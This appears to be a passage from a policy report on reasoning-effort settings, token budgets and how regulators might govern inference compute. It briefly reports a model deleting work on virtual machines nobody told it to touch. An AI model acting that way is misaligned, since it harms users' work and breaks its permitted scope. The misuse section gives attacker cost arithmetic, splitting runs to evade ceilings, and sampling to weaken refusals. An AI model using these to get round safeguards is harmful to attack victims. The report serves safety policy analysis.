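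Shortly after the ChatGPT router launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, The Decoder reports. A new family of models arrived at the same time, which may explain part of the increase. But the increase still suggests that many people will use a reasoning model if the product selects it for them, but not if they have to select it themselves.

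The best default depends on how much users lose when the setting is wrong for them, as well as on how many users each setting suits. Suppose that 30% of users do hard work that needs "high" effort, 70% do routine work for which "medium" is enough, and only a tenth of each group ever changes the setting. Then 27% of all users get too little effort if the default is "medium", and 63% get more than they need if it is "high". If too little effort leads to 10 minutes of repairs per task and too much adds a minute of waiting, the average loss is 2.7 minutes with "medium" and 0.6 with "high". If the repairs take only two minutes, "medium" is slightly better. Anthropic found that "medium" worked nearly as well on most tasks, but to justify the change it also needed to know how much users would lose on the rest.

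Hallie's official advice is to use the default for most tasks and, most of the time, not to think about the setting at all. This is reasonable, since few people want to run experiments before fixing a bug. But a deployer that gives this advice can't treat users' silence as agreement, and it takes on more responsibility for choosing the default well.

The newest models in Claude Code, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, default to "medium" effort again, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Opus 4.7 defaults to "xhigh", and every other model with effort levels defaults to "high". The return to "medium" differs from the March decision because, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at "medium" did at least as well as Opus 5 at "high" on coding and office work.

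Even an explicit choice can lapse. A user who saved "high" in Claude Code's older settings format keeps it on older models but starts at "medium" on Opus 5.5, and may not realize that the saved choice no longer applies. The "max" level normally lasts only one session, whereas "low" can persist indefinitely.

The effort level can also carry over from one model to another. If a safety filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code switches to Opus 4.8 and keeps the request's effort level. A session that began at Opus 5.5's default of "medium" therefore continues at "medium", although Opus 4.8 normally starts at "high".

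A deployer has to choose a default level of optimization because some requests don't specify one. But when it changes the default, it can keep existing users at their old level until they respond to a notice, and it can display the level in use. Neither step stops it from choosing a cheaper default for new users.

### Intermediaries

Many deployers reach a model through another company's software, which converts each request into the form that the developer's interface accepts. This conversion can drop settings. Anthropic's interface rejects a non-default temperature for Opus 4.7, whereas OpenRouter ignores the setting and the request succeeds. OpenRouter also ignores a token budget for reasoning, and it documents the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5.

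Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its fields for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although its "verbosity" field did control effort. If the travel company had used the ignored field to request "low" effort from Opus 4.7, the model would have run at its default of "high" until the correction and at "low" afterward. The assistant's behavior and costs would have changed that day without any change by the company.

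When a developer refuses a setting instead of silently dropping it, the request fails and somebody has to remove the setting or choose another model. This can interrupt a service, but it can also prompt someone to look for the cause, as with Cursor's failed requests to Opus 4.7. Refusals can still go unnoticed. The 142 failed requests to Fable 5, for example, did not show up in the product's error monitoring.

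When an intermediary drops a setting, the product keeps working and the deployer believes its choice is in effect. The deployer's log records the value it requested instead of the value the model used, so the log will be misleading if the deployer later investigates a bad reply.

The effort level a hosting company applies can substantially change a model's performance. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared companies that host gpt-oss-120b. The testers requested "high" effort and ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each service. The model scored 93.3% on most services but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running old software that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". After the fix, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

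Azure's customers could have run the same comparison, but Willison notes that a full set of tests on a hosting service can be expensive. A simple check for identical answers wouldn't work, because a model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero. OpenAI has since published a compatibility test that hosting companies can run on their own gpt-oss services.

Intermediaries can avoid dropping settings silently. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes an option, off by default, that sends a request only to companies that support all of its settings. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* describes software that reports an error unless the deployer has agreed to let it drop settings. LangWatch's *Parameter mapping* describes a compromise in which the software drops minor settings but lists them in the response, and refuses requests that couldn't work properly without the missing setting.

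| Intermediary | Unsupported setting, by default | Alternative the deployer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Ignored | Avoid companies that don't support it |
| LiteLLM | Error | Drop it |
| LangWatch | Minor settings dropped and listed; others refused | Refuse the request |

Dropping a setting can also reduce risk. If the travel company used LangWatch to ask a Claude model for eight drafts in a single request, that setting would be dropped and the company would get one draft. The chance of a false promise would fall from 8% to 1%, and predicted satisfaction would fall too. The company could find the reason in the list of dropped settings.

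An intermediary can also change what a setting means. For older Claude models, LangWatch converts an effort level into a token budget for reasoning:

budget = 1,024 + r × (output limit − 1,024)

Here r is 0.15 for "low" and 0.80 for "high". With the travel company's limit of 2,000 tokens per draft, "low" gives a reasoning budget of about 1,170 tokens and "high" about 1,805. A model that used its whole budget at "high" would have fewer than 200 tokens left for the letter. If the company raised the limit to 20,000 tokens, "low" would allow about 3,870 tokens of reasoning, more than twice what "high" allowed under the old limit.

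A deployer can check at little cost whether an effort setting has any effect. The travel company could send the same 50 requests at "low" and at the highest level, then compare the number of reasoning tokens on the bill. If the totals are about the same, something between the company and the model is probably ignoring the setting. The company would need to repeat the check whenever the model or the intermediary's software changed, because either change could stop the setting from working.

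## Control by the user and the risk of misuse

The customer with the cancelled flight can't change the travel company's settings, but people who work directly in ChatGPT or Claude Code can usually choose how much the model reasons. The argument for leaving that choice to them assumes that they know what the task is worth, can judge how much a setting will help, and bear the consequences. When all three assumptions hold, a company that overrides the user will usually make a worse decision. The argument is much weaker when a task can hurt people outside the conversation, because the user no longer bears the consequences.

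### What the task is worth

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with the router described in the previous section. OpenAI told users in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model. The router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request from the user. Paying subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking manually.

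Users complained immediately, but mostly about other changes. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT on the same day, and according to Willison (2025) the biggest complaint was the loss of GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Some users also found GPT-5 too reserved and professional, so OpenAI made it warmer on August 15.

The router broke on launch day and was down for part of it. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust when the router switched models, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to request reasoning manually.

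OpenAI restored some control to users on August 12. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and GPT-4o returned for everyone with a paid plan. OpenAI still expected most people to want "Auto". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users now had to make up for the router's failures, which might be even more complicated than before.

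This is only weak evidence that people want to decide how much a model reasons, since most of the anger was about a lost model. It is better evidence that they want a way to overrule an automatic choice when it goes wrong. People also know how much depends on the answer, which a router can't determine from the message alone. Suppose two people send the same question, asking whether a schedule change entitles them to a refund on a non-refundable fare. One is curious, and the other is about to cancel $3,000 of family flights. A minute of extra reasoning is worth far more to the second person.

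OpenAI has since moved further towards manual choice. In September 2025, it let Plus and Business subscribers choose between "Standard" and "Extended" thinking, and gave Pro subscribers "Light" and "Heavy" as well. It also made "Standard" the default, replacing "Extended" for Plus subscribers. That December, it removed automatic switching for free and Go users, saying this was "to maximize choice". In August 2026, it added a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers and a "Think" button for everyone else.

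OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels available in late 2026 as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Some automatic switching remains. ChatGPT Business has a setting that allows extra thinking while Instant is selected, but OpenAI says that in most Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer moves to a higher level by itself.

Users' choices are limited by the plan they pay for. A Plus subscriber can't select Extra High, even for an important question, and free users who press "Think" get more reasoning from a smaller model. A subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium. In a company's workspace, an administrator can restrict the choice further.

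So users generally know what a task is worth to them, but the rare use of reasoning models before the router suggests that many never act on it. ChatGPT lets people cut reasoning short with an "Answer now" button, which The Decoder attributes to most users' unwillingness to wait. An override like this is useful even to people who otherwise leave the settings alone, because they can use it when they notice that an answer is too slow or too shallow.

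### What a setting buys

Users are less able to judge what a higher level adds because, as Sun and colleagues argue, reasoning effort is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily verify even after using it. The meaning of a level can also change after the user has chosen it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for "Standard" and "Light" because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced "Extended" by mistake and didn't correct this until February 4, so users who had asked for more reasoning got less than before for 25 days.

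A user who had compared the levels in December would have had to repeat the comparison in January, and again after February 3, when OpenAI made another small cut to "Standard". Developers could help by announcing each change when they make it, though users still wouldn't know whether their own task needed the extra reasoning.

### When other people bear the harm

Someone who chooses too little reasoning for a question about their own taxes bears the consequences of a wrong answer, so they have a reason to choose carefully, even if they still choose badly. That reason disappears when the loss falls on somebody else, which can happen without any bad intent. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted work on three virtual machines that nobody had told it to touch. In a case like this, the person who set the effort level may not be the one whose work is deleted.

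Deliberate misuse is more serious, and AISI has measured how much worse larger token budgets could make it. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One was a company network that required a 32-step attack, and the other was an industrial control system that required seven steps.

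The researchers varied the token budget and found that performance rose roughly with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. They saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The operator needed no technical skill to obtain this gain, because raising the budget only means changing a number.

With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps on the company network. A 59% improvement would raise that to about 15.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours the team estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. The industrial network was much harder, and the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

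Later models finished the attack on the company network. AISI calls this exercise "The Last Ones" and now estimates that it would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found the same pattern in a set of narrower hacking tasks. About 8% of them were solved only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using results from ten models that had each attempted 71 such tasks five times. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show the most they could do.

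A model's time horizon is the length of the longest such task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because long horizons are hard to estimate. In earlier work measuring time horizons, AISI had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

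The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% more steeply when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with a small budget increasingly understate what a determined user could get from them.

Health questions gave a very different result. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 100 hard questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. Letting a model submit several answers helped more, but the test credited the best one. Models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it, so a patient who read only the final answer would miss much of the benefit.

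AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, an attacker is unusually well placed to benefit from a large budget, because someone trying to get into a system learns whether the attempt worked. The attacker therefore faces no hacking threshold that would make further search unattractive, unlike the refund desk with its satisfaction scorer.

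### What a malicious user gains and pays

An honest user has several reasons to stop increasing the budget. Waiting takes time, and a persistent agent may damage the user's own files. A malicious user pays for the computation, while the victims bear the harm. Let V be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, p(B) the chance of success with a budget of B tokens, and c the price of a token. The attacker's expected gain is then

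p(B) · V − c · B.

The formula doesn't include the victim's loss. The attacker does best by raising B until the next increase in the chance of success is worth less than the extra tokens cost.

AISI's figures suggest that this point can be very far up the scale. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every doubling of the tokens adds the same amount, as AISI roughly found, each one adds 5.4 percentage points. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million, costs about $5. An attacker would profit from paying for it if a successful attack brought in more than about $93. Even if the whole run cost $60, more than any of AISI's did, the threshold would be about $560.

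These sums leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as defenders who may respond and the risk of arrest. But the price of tokens alone will deter few people who expect to make thousands of dollars. On a flat-fee subscription, extra computation within the plan's allowance costs them nothing.

Repeated sampling or unusual sampling settings can also weaken a model's refusals, which gives a malicious user another reason to want control over them.

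### A ceiling for everyone

One remedy is to limit how many tokens any user can spend on a task. A ceiling of 10 million would have kept every model that AISI tested from completing "The Last Ones" in a single run, and many legitimate users would hardly notice it. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models improved when their budgets rose beyond those that testers typically use:

| Type of work | Budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
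|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
| Expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |

With a limit of 10 million tokens, users would keep all the gains in the table except the 0.3 points on software repairs. They would lose much more with a limit of 1 million, because AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. The mathematics figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

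However, benchmarks with short tasks understate how much a token ceiling would restrict legitimate work. AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens. It cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens while rebuilding an existing program from scratch, making progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. A ceiling of 10 million tokens would rule out even one such run, though the task has nothing to do with hacking.

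The ceiling would also limit defenders against attacks. Finding a flaw to repair can take as long a search as finding one to exploit, and computation is already expensive for many defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that do work such as patching open-source software. A low ceiling would keep them from spending those credits on the searches that need the largest budgets. Without an exception for researchers, it would also stop AISI from finding out what models can do above the limit.

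Attackers could divide their work into smaller runs. The model described earlier succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An attacker could split the 50 million tokens into 25 runs of 2 million. If each run has an independent 5% chance of success against the same target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. But if the model always succeeds against one target in twenty at the smaller budget and never against the rest, 25 runs against the same target do no better than one.

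Most tasks probably fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. On average, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks in the table. The share of solved tasks rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on software repairs. On the repairs, splitting helped only when each short run had at least 2.3 million tokens.

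Newer models gained less from splitting, and on the mathematics problems GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs. The comparison did not include the hacking exercises. In a network attack, as in software repair, later steps build on earlier ones, so a ceiling on each run might slow an attacker. But a user can carry notes from one run to the next. To be effective, the ceiling would have to apply to a customer's total use, and the developer would have to recognize a customer who opened several accounts.

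A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as models improve. On the simulated company network, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also needed fewer tokens for the hacking tasks they could solve. Whoever set the ceiling would therefore need to retest it with each new model and would probably have to keep lowering it, increasing the burden on everyone else.

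Relying on cost to limit how hard a system optimizes is no better, because prices are falling. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* puts the June 2026 price of Anthropic's two models at $50 per million output tokens, less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $40 for the successor. Output from Anthropic's strongest line of models has become more than 60% cheaper within the year. AISI notes that a capability too expensive for most people today may become affordable.

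No one can enforce a ceiling on open-weight models. One such model, Kimi K3, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, according to the US standards agency NIST.

A ceiling could still be useful as a checkpoint. Few ordinary tasks need tens of millions of tokens, so a developer could pause a run at 10 million and ask the user what it is for, or look at what it has done so far. An attacker could split the work to avoid the pause, but the developer might notice the pattern of related runs. A checkpoint is more practical than a fixed limit for everyone, but the developer needs a way to decide who may continue.

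### Higher limits for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic already make such decisions about security work, although they mainly vary which requests a model will answer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

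Approved customers can get more access. Forrester describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available at launch to selected partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Verified security professionals on paid plans can apply, but people doing everyday secure programming don't need to.

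OpenAI has taken a similar route. In May, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialized model. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of access for approved defenders and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

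Versions can differ greatly in how many security requests they answer. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test in which the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3% of such requests and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. The version in the Daybreak Blue tier answered about 2%, so admission to that tier made almost no difference for requests like these.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ration different things in different ways:

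| Arrangement | What the higher tier provides | How a customer qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plans | More reasoning, up to Extra High and Pro | By paying more |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | More help with security work | Identity check, monitoring, a legal agreement and, since September 2026, a hardware security key |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Fewer interruptions from security safeguards | Verification and a paid account |
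| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | A model for life sciences research | Approval for trusted access |

Charging for computation is a sensible way to ration it among honest users, because those with valuable tasks will pay for more. But attackers also have valuable tasks, so charging is a poor way to keep them from using large amounts of computation. A content filter that fails to recognize a harmful request also does nothing to limit how long the model works on it. AISI's results suggest that developers should give the amount of computation some of the attention they now give to content, at least in security work.

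Suppose that 1,000 customers want more than 10 million tokens per task for security work and that five of them are malicious. A ceiling of 10 million tokens would restrict all 1,000. A verification program that approves 95% of the honest customers and 10% of the malicious ones would give the larger budget to about 945 honest customers and an average of 0.5 malicious ones, and would wrongly refuse about 50 honest customers. Verification is the better policy unless the harm one malicious customer does with the larger budget exceeds the good that about 1,900 honest customers do with it.

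This comparison overstates the ceiling's benefit, since it assumes that no attacker gets around it by splitting runs or switching to an open-weight model. For attacks on ordinary company networks, a ratio of 1,900 to one seems high, and verification looks better. The same ratio might not be high for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could kill a great many people. There, a very strict limit for nearly everyone is easier to defend, and the share of malicious applicants who get approval matters far more than the number of honest ones who don't.

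Verification also has drawbacks. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days, according to Forrester, and OpenAI monitors Daybreak customers continuously. Verified accounts are also worth stealing, which is presumably why OpenAI now requires hardware keys. Small organizations may struggle with the process, and Anthropic's program excludes people on its free plan. OpenAI's free workspaces for labs that use GPT-Rosalind are so far open only to US universities.

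The developers also gain power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the company extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that some legitimate security work might also get the weaker model. A small hospital that can't get approval has less protection than a bank that can, even though attackers may target both.

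A developer could reduce these drawbacks by combining the two approaches. Most users would set their own budgets without a special ceiling. If a classifier linked a session to hacking or dangerous biology, the session would run under a low ceiling unless the customer had verified their identity and purpose. Based on Anthropic's figures for Fable 5, this ceiling would affect fewer than one session in twenty, and people with long programming or mathematics projects would rarely encounter it. Sessions that the classifier missed would not have this ceiling, so the developer would still need to investigate unusually large runs by unverified customers.

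## Control by regulators

A developer can set a low limit on how hard its system optimizes in sessions that its classifier links to hacking, and it can remove that limit whenever it likes. A regulator could make such a limit binding on every developer in its jurisdiction. So far, legislators have mostly written rules about how much computation goes into training a model, and regulators have little control over how hard the model optimizes after deployment.

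### What current law counts

The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk under the Act if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Drawing 512 drafts from the finished model, or running it at maximum effort, does not add to that count.

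Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. But the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has too few staff to evaluate every model. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the office can use it to decide which models to look at.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that California's SB 53 uses the same figure with a revenue test, and does not let regulators replace that figure with a test of capabilities. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers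 to test what could go wrong if someone ran a model with more computing power, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

According to recent papers, these regimes do not account for inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the EU Act's treatment of inference as "silent", and the abstract of *The Inference Gap* makes a similar claim about existing frameworks. The EU threshold does not account for inference, but the duties that apply to models above it do.

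In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers who sign the Code commit to evaluations that draw out what a model can do, for example by "adapting test-time compute [computation at inference], rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". At a minimum, their testers must get as much out of the model as likely malicious users could, and must test it in the way the developer expects customers to use it.

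The Code also covers changes after release. If more inference computation materially undermines a developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report to the AI Office. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. A signatory that tested a model only at "low" effort and then sold a "max" setting that made it much better at hacking would break both commitments.

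The Code still doesn't cover most of this report's cases. It was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The chapter doesn't specify a number of tokens, and it concentrates on four dangers: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A false promise of a refund isn't one of these dangers, and the travel company isn't a provider of a systemic-risk model. European regulators can therefore ask OpenAI how it tested GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort, but the Code gives them no reason to ask the travel company why it generates eight drafts.

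### Whether training thresholds still work

Regulators can't test every model, so they use training computation to pick out the few that are most likely to be dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that heavy use of inference threatens to break this approach. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. In powers of ten,

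effective training = actual training + 0.7 × increase in inference.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, and somebody runs it with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference. The exponent for equivalent training compute is then 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Some evidence supports this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. R1 still matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, according to Caparelli Piochi in *The Inference Gap*. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

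Ord is more cautious in a later report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He writes that inference "complicates" the use of thresholds, whereas in the essay he wrote of it "breaking" the strategy. He now stresses that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, and that many ways of using more inference stop helping after a while.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance program, tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that gains from extra tokens shrank and eventually stopped in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. The question matters to MIRI because its governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

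The post estimates that cutting training by one power of ten requires about 1.4 powers of ten more inference. That almost exactly matches Ord's rule, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. The underlying figures are slightly more favorable to Ord. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 powers of ten. At that rate, a tenfold increase in inference would be equivalent to about 0.86 powers of ten in training.

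Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore disagree mainly about how far the exchange can go. Ord's example works only if a model can still benefit from a 10,000-fold increase. The plateaus in the benchmark data make that doubtful for a single run, although newer models can generally use more tokens before plateauing. Training also affects how much a model gains from each extra token. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per token as gpt-oss-20b, which had a ninth as much training. On another benchmark, however, the smaller model gained more.

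The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which someone runs a model many times and keeps the attempts that work. An attacker who can test each attempt would probably do this, so a plateau within one run is only limited reassurance. The data are also sparse and come mostly from science and mathematics, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

Developers can also use inference during training. They run a model for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Ruiloba Portilla finds this threat to thresholds harder to dismiss, partly because the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year. Ord notes that this computation would count towards the EU threshold, but that the duties apply only when the developer puts the model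 on the EU market.

Regulators could count inference compute too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for any measure of performance. Ord objects that such a threshold would apply to uses of a model instead of to the model itself. The model behind the refund assistant could be below the threshold at the travel company and above it at a laboratory that ran it for a week on one problem. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from a lot of inference. The rule would then still apply to the model itself, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify.

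The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warn of the opposite problem, that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years when the duties suit only a handful. Both criticisms can be right, because a fixed threshold can cover many ordinary models and still miss a smaller one that is set to optimize very hard. A training threshold remains a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it can't be used to decide how hard those models may optimize.

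### Four kinds of requirement

A regulator that wanted to address inference directly could do four different things. They require very different amounts of knowledge.

| Requirement | What the regulator must know | Effect on the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value | The right number for each model, task and scorer | The company may draw at most the official number of drafts |
| Require a ceiling | Which products can do harm if they run without a limit | The company chooses a limit and its software enforces it |
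| Require tests up to the ceiling | Which harms to test for | Staff measure false promises at the highest permitted number of drafts |
| Require disclosure or logs | What an investigator would need | The company keeps the drafts, scores and settings |

The last three work best together. A company needs a ceiling to know how far to test, and without testing, that ceiling may be far too high. Logs show whether the software enforced it. A duty to test also gives companies a reason to choose modest ceilings. If the travel company had to check 200 replies at its highest permitted setting every time it changed the scorer, it would have little reason to permit 512 drafts when it normally uses eight.

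Some settings, such as Anthropic's "max" effort, have no natural upper limit. For these, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time. For example, testers might assume a criminal group with $10,000 and a month. They also suggest that developers hold an additional internal review before they deploy a model with extended reasoning. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would have to carry out such reviews.

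### Declared budgets, tests and reasoning logs

Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria, turned three of these ideas into specific proposals in 2026. The proposals would become technical annexes to the EU Code of Practice, and Caparelli Piochi argues that none requires a research breakthrough.

Under the first proposal, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call to the model. Auditors would check the declaration against signed specifications of the programming interface and the provider's logs. This fits closed models, where the provider controls the servers. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would accept a statement in the model's published description, which can inform users but can't limit them.

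A limit on each call does little to limit the total computation. An agent that makes 300 calls of 50,000 tokens each uses 15 million tokens without exceeding a declared maximum of 50,000 per call. Best-of-n sampling raises the same problem, since a declaration of 2,000 tokens per draft would be equally true with 8 drafts and with 512. Caparelli Piochi recognizes that agents can make hundreds of calls on one task, so it would make sense to require a second declaration covering the whole task. The deployer would have to make it, because the developer may see only separate requests.

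The proposal on testing would require evaluations of dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including the largest available in deployment. Auditors would use a benchmark calibrated to that maximum. The Code already commits signatories to much of this, but its wording lets developers choose the budgets. Specifying the maximum would make it easier to show that a developer had tested too little.

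Cost is a weak objection to tests of this size. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. With 20 times the computation per run, they would cost about $71,000, which is still small for a company that trains such models. Testers should also keep testing at lower computation budgets, because some failures are more common there. For example, gpt-oss-120b was much more likely to miss harm hidden in a long document at low effort.

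Caparelli Piochi's remaining proposal would require companies to log the full reasoning of models in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request. A hospital or bank using OpenAI's models could not keep this log alone, because it never receives the full reasoning. The developer has the reasoning but often can't tell that a use is high-risk unless the deployer says so. A workable rule would therefore require deployers to declare high-risk uses and developers to store the reasoning.

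The log may also be misleading, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. Caparelli Piochi would require developers to disclose whether they let a model reason internally without writing text or reward particular reasoning steps during training, since both practices can make the written reasoning less accurate. Disclosure would help an auditor judge how much to trust the log, but it wouldn't recover the missing reasoning. The proposals also don't cover distillation, which can make a small model more capable while it stays below the training threshold and uses little inference.

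### What the platforms can already do

Such rules depend on whether companies can measure and limit inference. Ansari, of the University of Chester, examined twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying reports, and seven for enforcement. Ansari's evidence came mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in May 2026.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have what Ansari calls a commercial technical substrate, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. The complete regulatory tool may still not exist. For example, providers publish capability test results, but no provider in the study signs them in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering. Ansari expects two of the other five mechanisms to be ready in two or three years and two more in five to ten. The last, measuring the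 energy each request uses, is speculative.

Token accounting is among the most mature tools regulators could use. With each response, providers report how many tokens the customer sent and received. They also count reasoning tokens separately and distinguish new text from text stored from an earlier request. Ansari concludes that a regulator that required these records could expect companies to comply soon.

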